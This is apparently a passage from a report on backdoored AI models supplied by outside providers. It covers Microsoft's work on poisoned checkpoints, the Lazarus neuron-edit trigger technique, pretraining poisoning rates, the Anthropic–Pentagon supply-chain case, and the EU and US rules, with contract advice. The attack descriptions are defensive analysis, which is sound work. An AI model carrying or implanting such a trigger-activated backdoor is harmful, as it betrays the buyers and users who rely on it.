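An honest provider can also deliver a backdoored model if somebody else tampers with it first. In November 2026, Microsoft published two pieces of research on this problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

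The other describes a technique called Lazarus. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), it changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a language model and needs no retraining. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a change of date. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, which Microsoft says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would allow. The company hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

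Both reports are about language models that act as agents. But image classifiers are kept in the same kinds of storage, and Hong and colleagues had already shown that hand edits to a few neurons work on them. This is decent evidence that a compromised provider is a realistic danger, but not that anyone's image classifier has been attacked this way.

The recommended defence is to compare the delivered weights with the originals. Normal fine-tuning changes most weights a little, while an implant like Lazarus changes a few of them a lot, so the comparison should reveal it. Pogorelec quotes a Microsoft researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. An honest provider can check because it has the originals, but the buyer of a proprietary classifier usually has nothing to compare it with.

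The originals may also contain a backdoor that the provider doesn't know about. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, considers an attacker who puts poisoned text on the public web and waits for a company to train on it. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a language model with 4 billion parameters ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, even though the later stages of training were clean. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

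### Can control over a model be a security risk in itself?

A dispute in the United States raises this question, though it concerns language models and did not start with the discovery of a backdoor. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. In February 2026 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

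Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. Both statutes define the risk as someone sabotaging a product or maliciously adding an unwanted function to it, which would fit a backdoored classifier. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers sabotage by an "adversary", while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers "any person", which includes an American supplier.

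In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside Anthropic's supply chain risk designation under the first statute. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim", and Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge considered the designation "unlawful retaliation".

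Anthropic lost under the second on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Two of the judges had hinted at this view in a hearing. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

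Supporters of the Pentagon argue that an army can't depend on a product whose maker may object to how it is used. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It adds that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology industry association CCIA also objects, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

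Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still going on in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

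The majority's reasoning is attractive for a buyer that can't inspect what it buys, because it depends on what the supplier could do rather than what anyone can prove it did. But every provider that hosts a classifier or sends updates to a sealed copy can influence its behavior, so the test doesn't help a buyer choose between them. A private company can buy from another supplier without meeting any legal test.

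### Which rules apply to the app and the car?

Several laws and standards deal with AI suppliers, product safety or cybersecurity. This is how they apply to the photo-screening app and the car in early December 2026:

| Rule | Dates | Photo app | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Not covered | Not directly covered |
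| EU product liability directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Covered | Not covered |
| UN Regulation 155 | All new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Not covered | Covered |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; voluntary | Not covered | Covered |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software from model year 2027 | Not covered | Covered only if the car can drive itself |
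| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Published March 2025; voluntary | Guidance | Guidance |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that names the attack. It requires companies that market high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Anyone who supplies a component for such a system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the company needs to comply. The Act calls the company that markets the finished system the "provider", which here would normally be the buyer.

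These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They also wouldn't apply to either of the two products. Screening photos for a marketplace isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Cars have their own approval system, and the Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules for cars. The duties would cover a classifier used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

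For that classifier, the Act lets the authorities demand the training data and, if other checks are insufficient, the source code. This might expose a provider that left thousands of doctored images in its dataset. But a dishonest provider could hand over a clean dataset that it never used, because the Act doesn't require a proof of training.

### Liability after an accident

The new product liability directive treats software as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. An injured driver could therefore claim against both the carmaker and the classifier's provider. The driver doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or malicious. The companies' liability isn't reduced even if a stranger put the sticker on the sign.

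The driver still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is hard when the defect is somewhere among millions of weights. Under the directive, if the driver presents a plausible case, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult, as long as the driver shows that a defect is likely.

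So a provider might have to produce its training records, but only after somebody has been hurt and has gone to court. Even then, a backdoor that no inspection can detect would go unfound. Unless national law provides otherwise, a company can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A carmaker might well use this defence for a cryptographic backdoor in a classifier it bought. No court has decided what happens when the supplier planted the defect itself.

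Only individuals can claim under the directive. A carmaker that has to recall 100,000 cars would have to rely on its contract.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including phone apps, but not to vehicles that go through EU type approval. It will require the maker of the second-hand app to take due care when using components from other firms, and to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the product's components. The list must include at least the top-level ones. An entry with the classifier's name and version would probably be enough, but it would not show how the provider trained the classifier.

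Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities since September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. These reports could help other buyers of the same classifier once somebody has found the backdoor. But the provider is the only company that knows about the backdoor from the start, and it isn't going to report it if it is selling access to it.

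These duties may not apply to a hosted classifier at all. The Act covers remote processing only if the product's manufacturer designed the software that does it, or if someone else designed that software under the manufacturer's responsibility.

### Rules for cars

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in Europe to run a cybersecurity management system and show an approval authority how they deal with risks from suppliers. Its list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which describes a backdoored classifier quite well. But the duty falls on the carmaker, which can only tell the authority what it knows. If it asks the provider for test reports and the results are good, it can satisfy the authority even if nobody has looked for a trigger.

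ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it make a structured argument that their AI is safe enough, with evidence about the training data and the tests. This helps against honest mistakes, such as a dataset with too few road signs in snow. But the evidence comes mostly from the people who built the system, so a malicious provider could still write a convincing argument.

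By contrast, the US connected-vehicle rule restricts software based on who supplies it rather than what it contains. It bans software for automated driving and for a car's external communications if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. Carmakers and importers have to declare each year that they comply. The ban has applied to software since model year 2027 and will apply to communications hardware from model year 2030.

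The rule addresses the worry about state pressure, at least for two states. It would not have helped against Crypto AG, whose customers thought they were buying from a neutral country and whose real owners used anonymous shares to hide their ownership. It may also not cover a road-sign classifier that only helps a human driver, because the part on automated driving applies to systems that can do all of the driving for a sustained period.

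NIST's taxonomy defines data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors, giving buyers and lawyers shared terms to use in contracts. It doesn't require a provider to disclose anything.

### What the buyer can put in the contract

None of these rules requires a provider to prove that a classifier has no backdoor, so a buyer that wants evidence has to ask for it. The contract can give the buyer, or an auditor that both sides trust, the right to inspect the training data, the training code and the records of each training run. Providers will resist this. A compromise is *escrow*, in which an independent firm holds sealed copies of all this material and opens them only if there is an accident or a well-founded suspicion.

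The buyer can also demand an *AI bill of materials*, which extends the ordinary list of software components to models. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for this. A useful bill would list the datasets, any public network the provider started from, and a fingerprint of the delivered weights. A buyer with an open copy could then download the public network and make the comparison that Microsoft recommends.

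The provider writes this list, and a malicious provider can lie in it. But a lie is often easier to prove than a backdoor. If the provider claims in the list that it trained the network from scratch, but the weights are nearly identical to those of a public network, the buyer can end the contract without finding a trigger or proving intent.

For the same reason, the contract should have the provider guarantee that it has added no hidden functions, and should state who pays for a recall. It should also state how long the provider has to keep its records, because a provider that deletes its training data after six months can't disclose it if a claim comes later. Claims under the product liability directive can arrive up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.
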